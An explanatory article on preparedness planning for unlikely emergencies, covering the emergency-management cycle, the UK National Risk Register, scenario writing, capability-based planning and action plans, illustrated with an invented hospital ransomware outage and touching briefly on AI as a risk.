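# Preparedness planning for unlikely emergencies, and its use against AI-enabled security incidents

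## What preparedness planning is

Preparedness planning is the work an organisation does before an emergency so that it can respond effectively. Its staff imagine an event, write down who will do what, rehearse the response, and correct the plan after each rehearsal. Hospitals, fire brigades, power companies, banks and governments do this. Some have begun to do it for AI-enabled security incidents, meaning breaches, frauds or disruptions in which an AI system is the attacker's tool, the target, or itself the cause. Planners developed these methods much earlier, for floods, fires, chemical spills and nuclear war.

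Besides plans, preparedness includes training, equipment, agreements with other organisations, and decisions about who has the authority to act. Strictly, as the US National Academies point out, it is only the part of emergency management that ensures a well-coordinated response, though people often use the word to mean all of emergency management.

### The emergency-management cycle

Emergency managers usually describe their work as a cycle of four phases. Mitigation makes an emergency less likely or less harmful, preparedness improves the response to it, response deals with it while it lasts, and recovery restores normal life afterwards. *An Elected Officials Guide to Emergency Management* (2023), from NEMA, the association of US state emergency managers, counts writing plans, training, exercises and public education as preparedness, and evacuation and rescue as response.

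Definitions of these terms vary somewhat. The US National Fire Protection Association's 2007 definitions, reproduced by the University of Akron, separate prevention, which stops an emergency from occurring, from mitigation, which reduces its severity. NEMA counts both as mitigation. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the planning guide of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), uses "prevention" only for acts of terrorism. The phases also overlap. For example, a town that rebuilds on higher ground after a flood is recovering from that flood and mitigating the next.

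An invented example illustrates the differences. A regional hospital has 400 beds and the only emergency department within an hour's drive. At 3:10 a.m. on a Sunday in January, a nurse cannot open a patient's record. Attackers who entered the hospital's network weeks earlier have begun to encrypt everything on it. By 4 a.m. the staff have lost the patient records, the laboratory results, the X-ray images, the pharmacy's electronic drug cabinets and the telephones, which run over the same network. Electricity, water and oxygen still work. The hospital has 310 inpatients, and an ambulance is bringing in a patient with a suspected stroke. The most senior person in the building is the night manager, and the only IT technician on call is at home, forty minutes away.

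Installing security updates and teaching staff to spot fraudulent emails would have been prevention. Dividing the network so that an attack on the office computers could not reach the pharmacy would have been mitigation. Preparedness would have meant printing blank drug charts, showing the nurses how to use them, and agreeing with another hospital that it would take stroke patients. Switching to paper and diverting ambulances on the Sunday itself is response. Recovery is rebuilding the servers and spending weeks typing the paper notes back into them. People who work on preparedness assume that the attack has happened despite prevention, and plan what the nurses will do next.

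### The planning loop

Preparedness has its own cycle, which FEMA describes as a continuous process of planning, organising, equipping, training, exercising, evaluating and taking corrective action. The simplest version has five steps: choosing scenarios, writing the plan, training, exercising and correcting problems.

A scenario is a described course of events, written to find out what a response would need. Unlike a forecast, it can be useful without coming true. The hospital's planners set their scenario's attack at ten past three on a Sunday because the building then has the fewest staff, not because they expect an attack then. They count the scenario a success if it leads them to notice that nobody on the night shift has permission to switch off the network. Planners often work from a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of an emergency that they still judge plausible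 enough to prepare for. For the hospital this might be the loss of every system for three weeks. Losing every system during an earthquake would be worse, but its planners might reasonably leave that out.

The planners use the scenario to work out which capabilities they need. A capability is something an organisation can do in an emergency, such as disconnecting a network within ten minutes. It requires more than owning the equipment or employing the right person. The hospital employs a technician who knows how to disconnect the network, but it lacks the capability at ten past three on Sunday because the technician is forty minutes away.

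Planners next write an action plan, which sets out who does what, in what order and on whose authority once a stated trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable condition that puts the plan, or one step of it, into effect, such as two wards reporting within fifteen minutes that they cannot open records. Disconnecting the network will also cut off systems that still work, so a night manager will hesitate to order it and will want to ring the chief executive first, but the telephones may not be working. Planners can deal with this by giving the night manager pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to take a disruptive emergency step without asking a superior at the time. They can also provide an action card, a one-page list of the first steps for one role.

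Training teaches the plan to the people who will carry it out. In some training, people also plan their own actions. A nurse might decide, "If the records screen freezes, I will fetch the paper charts from the box by the door." Psychologists call this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention.

An exercise is a rehearsal of the response to a scenario. Participants in a tabletop exercise only talk through their decisions, while those in an operations-based exercise carry out their tasks, in anything from a single drill to a full-scale simulation. Afterwards, somebody writes an after-action report describing what went well, what went badly and what should be corrected. Organisations also write these reports after real emergencies. The planners then revise the plan and repeat the process, if only because staff and computer systems change.

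A hospital can therefore have a written plan but have done very little planning. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994), the disaster sociologist E. L. Quarantelli warned that communities sometimes think they are prepared merely because they have a formal written plan. He listed the plan alongside meetings, drills, mutual aid agreements, stocks of material and informal links between groups that would have to work together.

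President Eisenhower had put it more sharply in a speech of 14 November 1957, which the Eisenhower Library quotes: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He reasoned that an emergency is by definition unexpected and so will not happen as planned, but that people who have not been planning cannot start work, "intelligently at least". "Worthless" is too strong for the hospital, where a printed list of the patients on each ward is useful at four in the morning even if nobody remembers the meeting that produced it. FEMA more mildly says that planners should treat the process and the relationships it creates as no less important than the document, and that responders should adapt the plan to the situation instead of following it to the letter.

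### Why unlikely emergencies are different

A fire brigade in a large city fights house fires so often that its crews get their practice on the job. If they lay out their hoses badly at one fire, they find out immediately and can do it better at the next. Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who founded a crisis-leadership programme at Harvard, call such emergencies "routine", even when they are large. LoBianco explains in a 2025 article on their work that societies have built specialised organisations to handle routine emergencies, with skilled staff, stockpiles, tested plans and leaders who rose by doing the job well.

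The hospital has none of this for the loss of all its computers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a loss is one in a hundred each year. A manager who stays for ten years then has slightly less than a one in ten chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Most of the people who write, approve and learn the plan will never use it or find out whether it is any good. Over those ten years, a hospital with an excellent plan and a hospital with a useless one will most likely both have no disaster on record. When an attack does come, it will be the plan's first real test and may be its only one.

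Experience of smaller emergencies helps less than one would expect and can mislead. When one program stops working, hospital staff know to ring the IT help desk and wait. On the Sunday in January the telephones are down, and waiting gives the attackers time to encrypt more of the network. Quarantelli argued that a disaster differs from an everyday emergency in kind as well as in size. Ambulance crews learn to get patients to hospital fast, but after a disaster with many casualties this can overload the nearest emergency department while others are half empty. Fire crews learn to attack a fire at once, but some have turned a minor accident into a major one by doing so when unidentified chemicals were involved.

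Disasters also bring together organisations that have never worked with one another. At a large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, researchers cited by Quarantelli counted 346 organisations on site. Some responders told his centre's interviewers that disasters needed no special planning because they were ordinary work on a larger scale, but he thought this was simply wrong. His evidence came mostly from developed countries, and he presented his criteria as necessary for good planning but did not claim they were sufficient.

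Howitt and Leonard reserve the word "crisis" for emergencies with a large element of novelty, which can come from extreme scale, a hazard nobody has met before, or several emergencies at once, as when an earthquake and tsunami set off the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. LoBianco reports that they want leaders in a crisis to improvise, consult widely and expect mistakes, because established tactics may be insufficient or even harmful.

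An unlikely emergency is not always a new one, however. Losing every computer would be a once-in-a-career event for this hospital, but criminals have caused the same loss at many others, whose staff know what broke and in what order. The hospital's planners can learn from that experience. FEMA likewise advises planners to start from other jurisdictions' plans as well as their own past after-action reports. An emergency that no organisation has yet been through is harder to plan for because there is no such experience to draw on.

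### From civil defence to resilience

Governments gave relief after disasters long before they planned for them. FEMA begins its own history in 1803, when the US Congress suspended bond payments for several months for the merchants of Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after a fire destroyed much of the seaport. Large-scale planning came with civil defence, the effort to protect civilians from enemy attack, which during the Cold War meant mainly nuclear attack. FEMA's *A Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning*, a web page from 2009, traces part of the agency's planning guidance back to the Federal Civil Defense Guide of the 1960s.

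By the 1970s many US bodies were each responsible for part of emergency planning, and the power company, police, fire department and county in a single area might each have a plan that ignored the others. According to FEMA, President Carter's 1978 reorganisation plan merged five agencies, along with functions from several departments, into one. *Executive Order 12127* (Carter, 1979) established the new agency, FEMA, on 1 April 1979. In July Carter made it responsible for both emergency management and civil defence.

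An agency with both jobs had good reason to favour the all-hazards approach, in which planners prepare for the tasks that many kinds of emergency have in common. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all force officials to evacuate people and open shelters, and FEMA observes that these general tasks hardly change between emergencies. A community therefore writes one base plan for the common tasks and adds short annexes for particular hazards, including one for cyber incidents. Quarantelli's research supports this approach. He found that the same kinds of warning persuade people to leave whether the danger is a cyclone or radioactive fallout. His findings apply only in part to deliberate attacks, because he wrote about natural and technological disasters, where no one watches the response and adapts to it as the hospital's attackers can.

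After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism moved to the centre of US planning. Presidential directives followed on managing domestic incidents (2003) and on national preparedness (2011). The 2011 directive made "a secure and resilient nation" the official goal. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going under a shock and to restore the rest quickly. Planning for it focuses less on rescuing victims and more on the services everyone depends on, many of which private companies run. Companies called much the same aim business continuity, which means working out which activities the firm cannot do without and how to continue them after losing a building, a supplier or a computer system. The hospital needs both emergency response and business continuity, because it has to look after casualties and also keep running without its computers.

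The all-hazards approach has since lost its official standing in Washington. *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) told officials to review the directives of 2003 and 2011 and to "move away from an all-hazards approach". For policy on critical infrastructure, it asked for a "risk-informed" approach instead. The two are less opposed than this wording implies, since FEMA had already called for planning that was both. The order also called for a National Risk Register, which would quantify natural and deliberate threats to the country's infrastructure and help guide federal budgets. Trump also wanted states, localities and individuals to take over more of the work, and for a time his administration meant to abolish FEMA. *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026) reports that David Richardson, who pursued that goal as the agency's head in 2025, now says the administration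 has given it up. The agency is rebuilding, but according to *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026), states do not know how much federal help they can count on, which makes it hard for them to write plans that rely on any.

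## Choosing which unlikely emergencies to plan for

The hospital's planners cannot prepare for everything. The hospital might lose its computers, power or water, or suddenly receive the casualties of a train crash, and planning for one of these takes money and staff time away from the others. To choose, the planners have to compare emergencies that have not happened.

### Probability times loss

Most comparisons start from two estimates: how likely the event is, and how much it would cost. Suppose the planners learn that criminals are attacking more hospitals, and raise their estimate of the yearly chance of losing every computer from 1% to 2%. The hospital then has a 98% chance of getting through any one year. If the years are independent of one another, its chance of getting through ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For a yearly chance p and a period of n years, the chance of at least one event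 is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and here it comes to about 18%. Simply multiplying 2% by ten gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two attacks twice.

The expected annual loss is the yearly chance multiplied by the cost. If the hospital has a 2% chance each year of losing every computer, and that would cost £40 million, the expected loss is £0.8 million a year. This is an average over many years or many similar hospitals. The hospital will pay nothing in most years and £40 million in a very bad one. A plan that cut the loss by a quarter would save £10 million in each attack, or an average of £200,000 a year. If the paper charts, radios and training time cost £120,000 a year, the plan saves more than it costs on average.

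The least reliable number in this calculation is p, the yearly chance of the emergency. An insurer can count house fires, but nobody can count how often this hospital loses every computer, and figures from other hospitals go out of date as attackers change their methods. If the true chance is 0.5%, the plan is worth only £50,000 a year, less than it costs. If it is 5%, the plan is worth £500,000. The plan pays for itself if the chance is above 1.2%, which is £120,000 divided by £10 million, so the planners only have to agree whether the chance is above or below 1.2%. That is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

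The £40 million is also a guess, and a single figure can leave out the cases that matter most. Suppose that in one attack out of ten the criminals also destroy the backups, raising the cost to £400 million. The average cost of an attack is then 0.9 × £40 million + 0.1 × £400 million = £76 million. The expected loss has nearly doubled, although the typical attack still costs £40 million.

Expected loss is also the same for a certain bill of £0.8 million every year and a 2% chance each year of losing £40 million. A hospital with £15 million in reserve can budget for the annual bill, but a £40 million loss might close it. An organisation facing a ruinous loss can therefore sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as households do when they insure against fire. Irreversible losses raise the same difficulty, because later good years can't make up for patients' deaths. Expected loss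 is still useful for checking whether a plan's cost is roughly right, but it is a poor way to rank catastrophes.

### Why people and governments prepare too little

People often fail to prepare for unlikely disasters even when the expected benefit clearly exceeds the cost. The economist Howard Kunreuther spent decades studying why Americans who live on flood plains don't insure their homes, and concluded that many of them treat a small enough probability as zero. Between 1992 and 1997, only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance, according to earlier research cited in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Kunreuther and Robert Meyer added that people look only a short way ahead, forget past disasters, and are reassured when their neighbours haven't prepared either.

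One of their remedies is to state the risk over a longer period, using the formula above. A homeowner who ignores a 1% chance of flooding each year may pay attention to a 22% chance over 25 years, though the two figures describe the same risk (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22). The hospital's planners could likewise tell their board about an 18% chance over ten years instead of 2% a year. Some neglect is reasonable, however. Healy and Malhotra cite Kunreuther's finding that government relief often makes up for missing insurance. A household that expects this relief has less reason to buy insurance.

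Governments also under-prepare, and voters may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time to control for lasting differences between counties, and also adjusted for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

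Federal budgets matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, nearly sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding grants to fire departments, which were mostly a response to terrorism. Yet counties that received more preparedness money suffered less damage later. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

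Much of the spending behind the $15 figure, which planners often quote in support of plans and exercises, went on flood control, beach protection and similar works. Emergency managers would usually count these as mitigation. When the two researchers looked separately at spending meant to improve the response to disasters, they found no clear effect on damage. Such spending may still be useful, because they measured damage to property and crops, and their data would not include lives saved by a rehearsed evacuation.

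Later researchers have questioned whether voters are so indifferent. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes work by the political scientist Michael Bechtel, who found that opponents of preparedness spending mostly lacked information about its advantages, and that inexperience with disasters did not explain their views. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* concludes that legislators underestimate the public's interest. Both findings are compatible with the election results, because a voter can favour preparedness in principle without knowing which politician paid for it.

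Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why relief wins votes. Relief often comes as a payment to a particular person, while a levee protects everybody a little. A president can hand out relief within weeks, but the flood that justifies a levee may come after he has left office. Voters also cannot see how bad the flood would have been without the levee. This last problem is called the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes the danger look exaggerated and the money look wasted.

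The standard example is the "millennium bug". Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Companies and governments spent, by common estimates, more than $300 billion worldwide on finding and fixing these programs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided it had been a false alarm. A better argument for that view was that Italy and other countries that had done much less also had little trouble. Defenders replied that those countries had fewer old custom-made programs and relied on software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Some faults did slip through. A laboratory computer in Sheffield, for instance, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

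A quiet outcome alone could not settle this dispute, and officials who wasted money can also use the paradox to defend themselves, since they can always say that the preparations worked. Comparing similar organisations that prepared to different degrees gives better evidence. The hospital's planners should expect an even worse reception than the programmers had, because even if their plan cuts the cost of an attack from £40 million to £30 million, the board will see only the £30 million loss.

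### How the UK ranks its risks

A national government has the hospital's problem on a larger scale, with dozens of emergencies to compare and a different department responsible for each. The UK has documented its method in unusual detail. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, produces a classified National Security Risk Assessment and has published an external version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, ranging from heatwaves to an attack on a NATO ally.

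For each risk, officials in the responsible department write a reasonable worst-case scenario. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), the river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks, and the pandemic scenario has half the population falling ill. A House of Lords committee, in UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, called the choice of scenario subjective, somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely one.

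The department then scores the scenario. For floods and accidents, officials estimate likelihood from data and models. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and express the result as a percentage. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, and scores 2 to 5 start at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so each step up means a chance about five times as high. Officials also score the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine them into one impact score from 1 to 5. Panels of outside experts challenge the results. Finally, the Cabinet Office plots every risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

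Planners use the grid to decide which risks need plans of their own. Under an earlier method document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials write specific plans mainly for the risks with the highest combined scores. For the rest, they prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of a public service. A high position on the grid does not ensure a good plan. Pandemic influenza had been in the top tier since 2010, yet the country was unprepared for Covid-19. According to the UK Parliament report, the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit had no power to audit the plans of other departments.

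Officials estimate the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five, so an attack can score lower than an equally likely accident. If each has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3, while the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4. The UK government uses a shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change much more quickly, which is a good reason not to forecast them far ahead. But a planner who buys equipment or trains staff would still have them in the fourth year, and should care about the chance of an attack then.

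The 2019 assessment used a two-year horizon for every risk. The document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry generally required officials to show at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event happening in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show credible evidence that someone had the intent and means to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. The document wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. This mistake suggests that people find such small probabilities hard to work with.

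These rules could exclude a novel risk even if it was quite likely. Officials could set a risk aside because its likelihood fell below the floor or because they had too little evidence to assess it, and something that has never happened leaves little evidence. Hilton warned the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment captured risks of very uncertain likelihood poorly, and that the UK was probably ill prepared for them as a result. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, on the time horizon: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

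According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the government then extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for attacks. It also replaced a pandemic scenario modelled on influenza with a broader one. The method section of the 2026 guide contains no 1-in-100,000 floor, so that rule may have lapsed.

The revised assessment also covers only acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. Officials now deal separately with chronic risks, which do their damage gradually. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists 26 of them. The government classes AI as chronic, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, though departments must also show how each chronic risk makes particular emergencies worse. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and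 colleagues (2026) object that a short horizon and a likelihood floor exclude the kind of uncertain, novel risk that advanced AI poses. They describe the horizon as two years, though that now applies only to attacks, and they note that some forecasts put AI risks far above the floor of 1 in 100,000. The floor is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for AI than the lack of past cases and the classification as chronic.

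Other critics want officials to rely less on likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office, recommended in *Building resilience* that impact and preparedness should drive decisions, and that planners should consider several scenarios for each risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed also assessing vulnerability, including how well existing safeguards work and how fast an emergency would develop. These changes would help with risks that nobody can quantify. Officials would still need to consider likelihood, because a government with a limited budget that ignores it is in effect treating an asteroid strike and a winter flood as equally probable.

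### Writing scenarios

Long before governments kept risk registers, planners used scenarios to think about events with no track record. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US air force, studied how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. He had no past nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed powers to study, so he wrote out imaginary sequences of events, one decision at a time, and called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film-making. A general reading a scenario had to consider what he would do at each step and what the other side would do next. Critics accused Kahn of making nuclear war seem acceptable by describing it so calmly. He answered that refusing to think about it would not make it less likely.

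Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the method for business in the early 1970s. Shell's managers expected demand for oil to keep growing and producers to keep meeting it. Wack's team noticed that some exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend and so had little reason to pump more. The team wrote scenarios in which the oil price rose sharply, and presented them to managers before the price jumped in late 1973. In a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, Wack recalled that managers could do nothing with his first scenarios, which merely combined the obvious uncertainties. The later ones worked because they separated what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain, and showed managers that their own expectations could not come true. Shell is widely said to have adapted faster than its rivals, though much of the evidence comes from its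 own planners.

Shell still writes scenarios, some of them reaching to 2100, and other companies use similar methods. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes how the operator of Britain's electricity system wrote four scenarios for the years to 2050, varying how fast the country cuts carbon emissions and how much society changes. The hospital's planners could do something similar on one sheet of paper. They might choose two uncertainties about losing their computers: whether the loss lasts two days or three weeks, and whether it affects only their hospital or every hospital in the region. Combining these gives four scenarios. In two of them, the neighbouring hospital that agreed to take stroke patients has also lost its computers and may be unable to take them. Planners might miss this problem if they considered only a single worst case at their own hospital.

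The psychologist Gary Klein devised an exercise called the premortem for finding weaknesses of this kind in a plan. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the leader then collects one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out. At the hospital, a nurse might write that the box of paper charts was in a locked office, and a pharmacist might write that the printed charts listed drugs the hospital had stopped using. Because everyone has been asked to explain a failure, someone who would not tell a manager that the plan is bad can criticise it more easily.

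The evidence for the premortem is encouraging but limited. In 2007 Klein wrote that, according to research from 1989, people are about 30% better at identifying the causes of an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. That research found that people gave more reasons when told that an outcome was certain, but it did not establish that the reasons were correct. In a later experiment, Klein and two colleagues asked people to review a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not test whether the premortem produced better plans.

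Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than a broader one that includes it, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In a study they reported in 1983, one group estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than a thousand. The earthquake version got higher estimates, averaging about 3.1% against 2.2%, even though every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. The added cause made the story easier to believe. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake in another of their experiments.

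They broke the rule that the chance of two things both happening is never greater than the chance of either one. Suppose the hospital has a 2% chance each year of an attack that disables every computer, that half of such attacks come at night or at a weekend, and that a third of those also knock out the telephones. The chance of an attack at night or at a weekend that disables both the computers and the telephones is then 2% × ½ × ⅓, or about 0.3%. A board member who has just heard the Sunday night story told well may think it more likely than the computers failing at all.

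Planners still need the detail, because it is how they find out that nobody on the night shift has permission to switch off the network. They can use the full story to work out what a response needs, and estimate probability only for the general event, the loss of every computer at any hour and from any cause. The British method makes this difficult because officials score the likelihood of the written scenario itself. Each detail that a department adds should lower the score, but the conjunction fallacy tends to raise it. The older rules partly guarded against this by asking departments for generic scenarios and allowing officials to exclude risks with overly specific descriptions.

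### Starting from capabilities

Capability-based planning avoids some of these problems because planners don't have to decide which emergency is most likely. They collect a varied set of scenarios, list the capabilities each would require, and fund those that recur across scenarios. The table below is an invented example of this method for the hospital, using five scenarios. One is a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment.

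| Capability | Ransomware attack | Flooded server room | Two-day regional power cut | Faulty software update | Fire at the nearest other hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling in off-duty staff | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Working from paper charts | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Communicating without telephones | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Sending ambulances elsewhere | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 |
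| Disconnecting the network | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| Opening a closed ward | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

The hospital can see that it should be able to call in its off-duty staff without estimating any probabilities. The resulting plan is also less fragile than one built around a single scenario, because an emergency that is not in the table, such as a burst water main, will probably need several of the same things. Tim Watson, a cyber-security professor quoted in the UK Parliament report, made a similar argument to the Lords committee. He thought it worth listing particular dangers, but warned that organisations which optimise for the list often damage their general ability to cope.

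The totals depend heavily on which scenarios go into the table. If the planners replaced the flood, the faulty update and the fire with three more kinds of ransomware attack, the total for disconnecting the network would rise from one to four, and nobody would think of opening a closed ward.

In the mid-2000s, US federal officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and derived from them the Target Capabilities List, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2007. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Four of the 15 involved attacks with poisonous chemicals, so the ability to treat chemical casualties came up at least four times, while an ability needed only for a hurricane came up once. The scenarios reflected the fears of the years just after 2001, and Mengesha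 and colleagues add that they kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

To limit this kind of bias, they recommend deciding how scenarios should differ before writing any, then covering every combination of those differences. Three yes-or-no questions give 2³ = 8 scenarios. For the hospital, the questions might be whether the cause is deliberate, whether it affects the whole region, and whether it lasts for weeks. One of the eight is an accidental, regional failure lasting for weeks, which the planners would probably not have thought of otherwise. A severe solar storm could cause such a failure. According to the UK Parliament report, a storm like this could disable the emergency services' communications system and damage transformers that take weeks or months to repair.

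Planners still have to choose among the capabilities, and methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty can help. Uncertainty is "deep" when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are. RAND researchers developed one of these methods, Robust Decision Making, in the early 2000s. Its users look for an option that does acceptably well across many futures, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future.

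Suppose the hospital can afford only one of two equally priced packages. A specialist package would save £15 million in a ransomware attack and nothing in any other emergency. A general package would save £9 million in a ransomware attack, a flooded server room or a faulty update. If the yearly chance of ransomware is 2% and the other two events together have a chance of 1%, the specialist package is worth £300,000 a year and the general one £270,000. If both chances are 1.5%, the specialist package is worth £225,000 and the general one still £270,000. Changing each estimate by half a percentage point therefore changes which package is better, and nobody can estimate the chances that precisely.

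The planners could instead ask how much they might regret each choice. With the general package, the worst regret is the extra £6 million that the specialist one would have saved in a ransomware attack. With the specialist package, it is the £9 million lost in a flood or a faulty update. The rule of keeping the worst regret as small as possible therefore favours the general package, and it needs no probabilities. Its weakness is that it would give the same answer even if floods were almost impossible. It is most useful when planners do not know the odds. They can also commit to reviewing the choice if an agreed sign appears, such as a second flood in the same street. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Dutch flood planners and US defence planners work in a similar way, by monitoring and adjusting.

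The most common complaint about capability-based planning is that it lists many capabilities without showing which ones to fund. Almost any capability helps in some scenario, and the hospital cannot buy them all. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a broad set of scenarios generates far more capabilities than any government could afford, and they suggest giving priority to a capability if it is valuable across many futures or if it gives inexpensive protection against the most severe ones. Disconnecting the network scored one out of five in the hospital's table, so it is not valuable across many futures, but it does give inexpensive protection against the most severe ones. When Mengesha and colleagues piloted the method on AI, most of the decision rules they tried led to nearly the same ranking, though they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities.

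A more awkward objection is that the method still relies on probabilities implicitly. When planners count how often a capability recurs across a set of scenarios, they give every scenario in the set equal weight and every omitted scenario none. Mengesha and colleagues concede this. If planners assign weights explicitly, they are predicting again, and if they don't, the choice of scenarios determines the weights. They reply that choosing the set openly at least lets other people see the bias and argue with it. They also say that their method ranks priorities but does not allocate money.

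The hospital's planners can use the break-even calculation again to compare costs. Training the night staff to disconnect the network, and giving the night manager authority to order it, might cost £2,000 a year. If this saves £10 million in an attack, it pays for itself at any yearly chance above 0.02%, or one attack in five thousand years. A standby computer system that costs £1.5 million a year and saves £30 million in an attack pays for itself only if the yearly chance is above 5%. The planners estimate the chance at 2%, which is too low to justify the standby system. The training is worth its cost unless that estimate is more than a hundred times too high.

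## Turning a scenario into an action plan

In the hospital's scenario, nobody on duty that Sunday, including the night manager, could have disconnected the network. Before an attack happens, an action plan has to ensure that someone on duty can.

### What the plan has to settle

FEMA advises planners to lay a scenario out along a timeline and mark the decision points, when a leader will have to choose between courses of action. Planners then list the tasks and answer seven questions about each: what the action is, who is responsible, when it should happen, how long it will take and how much time is available, what has to happen first, what happens next, and what the responsible person needs. The questions come from the 2021 version of FEMA's guide, though local governments also circulate a copy from FEMA dated May 2025.

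When the planners ask what has to happen before someone can disconnect the network, they find that the technician has to drive for forty minutes. FEMA tells planners to look for single points of failure, meaning tasks that make the whole operation collapse if nobody completes them. The drive is one of these, since the plan depends on one person making it. The planners therefore have a labelled red switch installed in the switchboard room to cut the whole network, and they teach every night operator to use it.

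Two people should be able to agree on whether a trigger has occurred. Reports from two wards that they cannot open records are a better trigger than "a suspected cyber attack", because the manager can check the reports, whereas she might suspect an attack an hour before the technician does. AI developers use a similar device when they promise extra safeguards once a model passes a stated threshold. A trigger can also give an attacker an opening. FEMA suggests having outsiders read a plan as a potential attacker would, and one of them might notice that a prankster could shut down this hospital by ringing the manager twice and pretending to be a nurse. To guard against this, she should send a porter to look at the screens on one of the wards before she acts.

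The planners also have to decide who can declare the emergency, which puts the whole plan into effect. They name a role, the night duty manager, because the person in it changes every shift. They also list deputies in order, starting with the senior nurse in the emergency department. *Emergency Management 101 Toolkit* (Bernal, Chamorro and colleagues, 2026), a guide for small US local governments, likewise recommends that leaders settle the order of succession beforehand. The hospital's plan should add that a deputy takes over if the manager does not answer within five minutes. Otherwise the deputy may spend the first hour waiting for an answer.

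Overlapping roles cause similar delays. When two organisations do the same kind of task, FEMA recommends giving one primary responsibility and the other a supporting role. In this hospital, the pharmacy might assume the wards will unlock the drug cabinets while the wards wait for the pharmacy. The planners put the pharmacy in charge by day and the senior ward nurses in charge at night, when the pharmacy is closed.

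The planners order the first hour's steps by how soon a delay would hurt a patient. An ambulance is already bringing in someone with a suspected stroke, so redirecting it comes before telling the chief executive. Giving the night manager authority in advance saves more time, but she will trust it only if it is specific. The plan should state each step, what triggers it, who may take it and whom that person must tell afterwards. Under FEMA's guide, senior officials sign a statement at the front of the plan that makes it official and assigns authority to carry it out. The hospital's chief executive can sign a shorter version that the night manager keeps with her.

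Fallback communications must not depend on the systems that have failed. The hospital would lose both its telephones and the shared drive that holds the staff telephone list, so the planners buy radios and a mobile phone, and print the list. They also tell staff not to discuss the response over hospital email, because attackers inside the network may be reading it. FEMA's *Planning Guides* include one on cyber incidents, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which the first step is to identify critical services and what they depend on. An hour spent on that step would probably have revealed the problem with the telephones.

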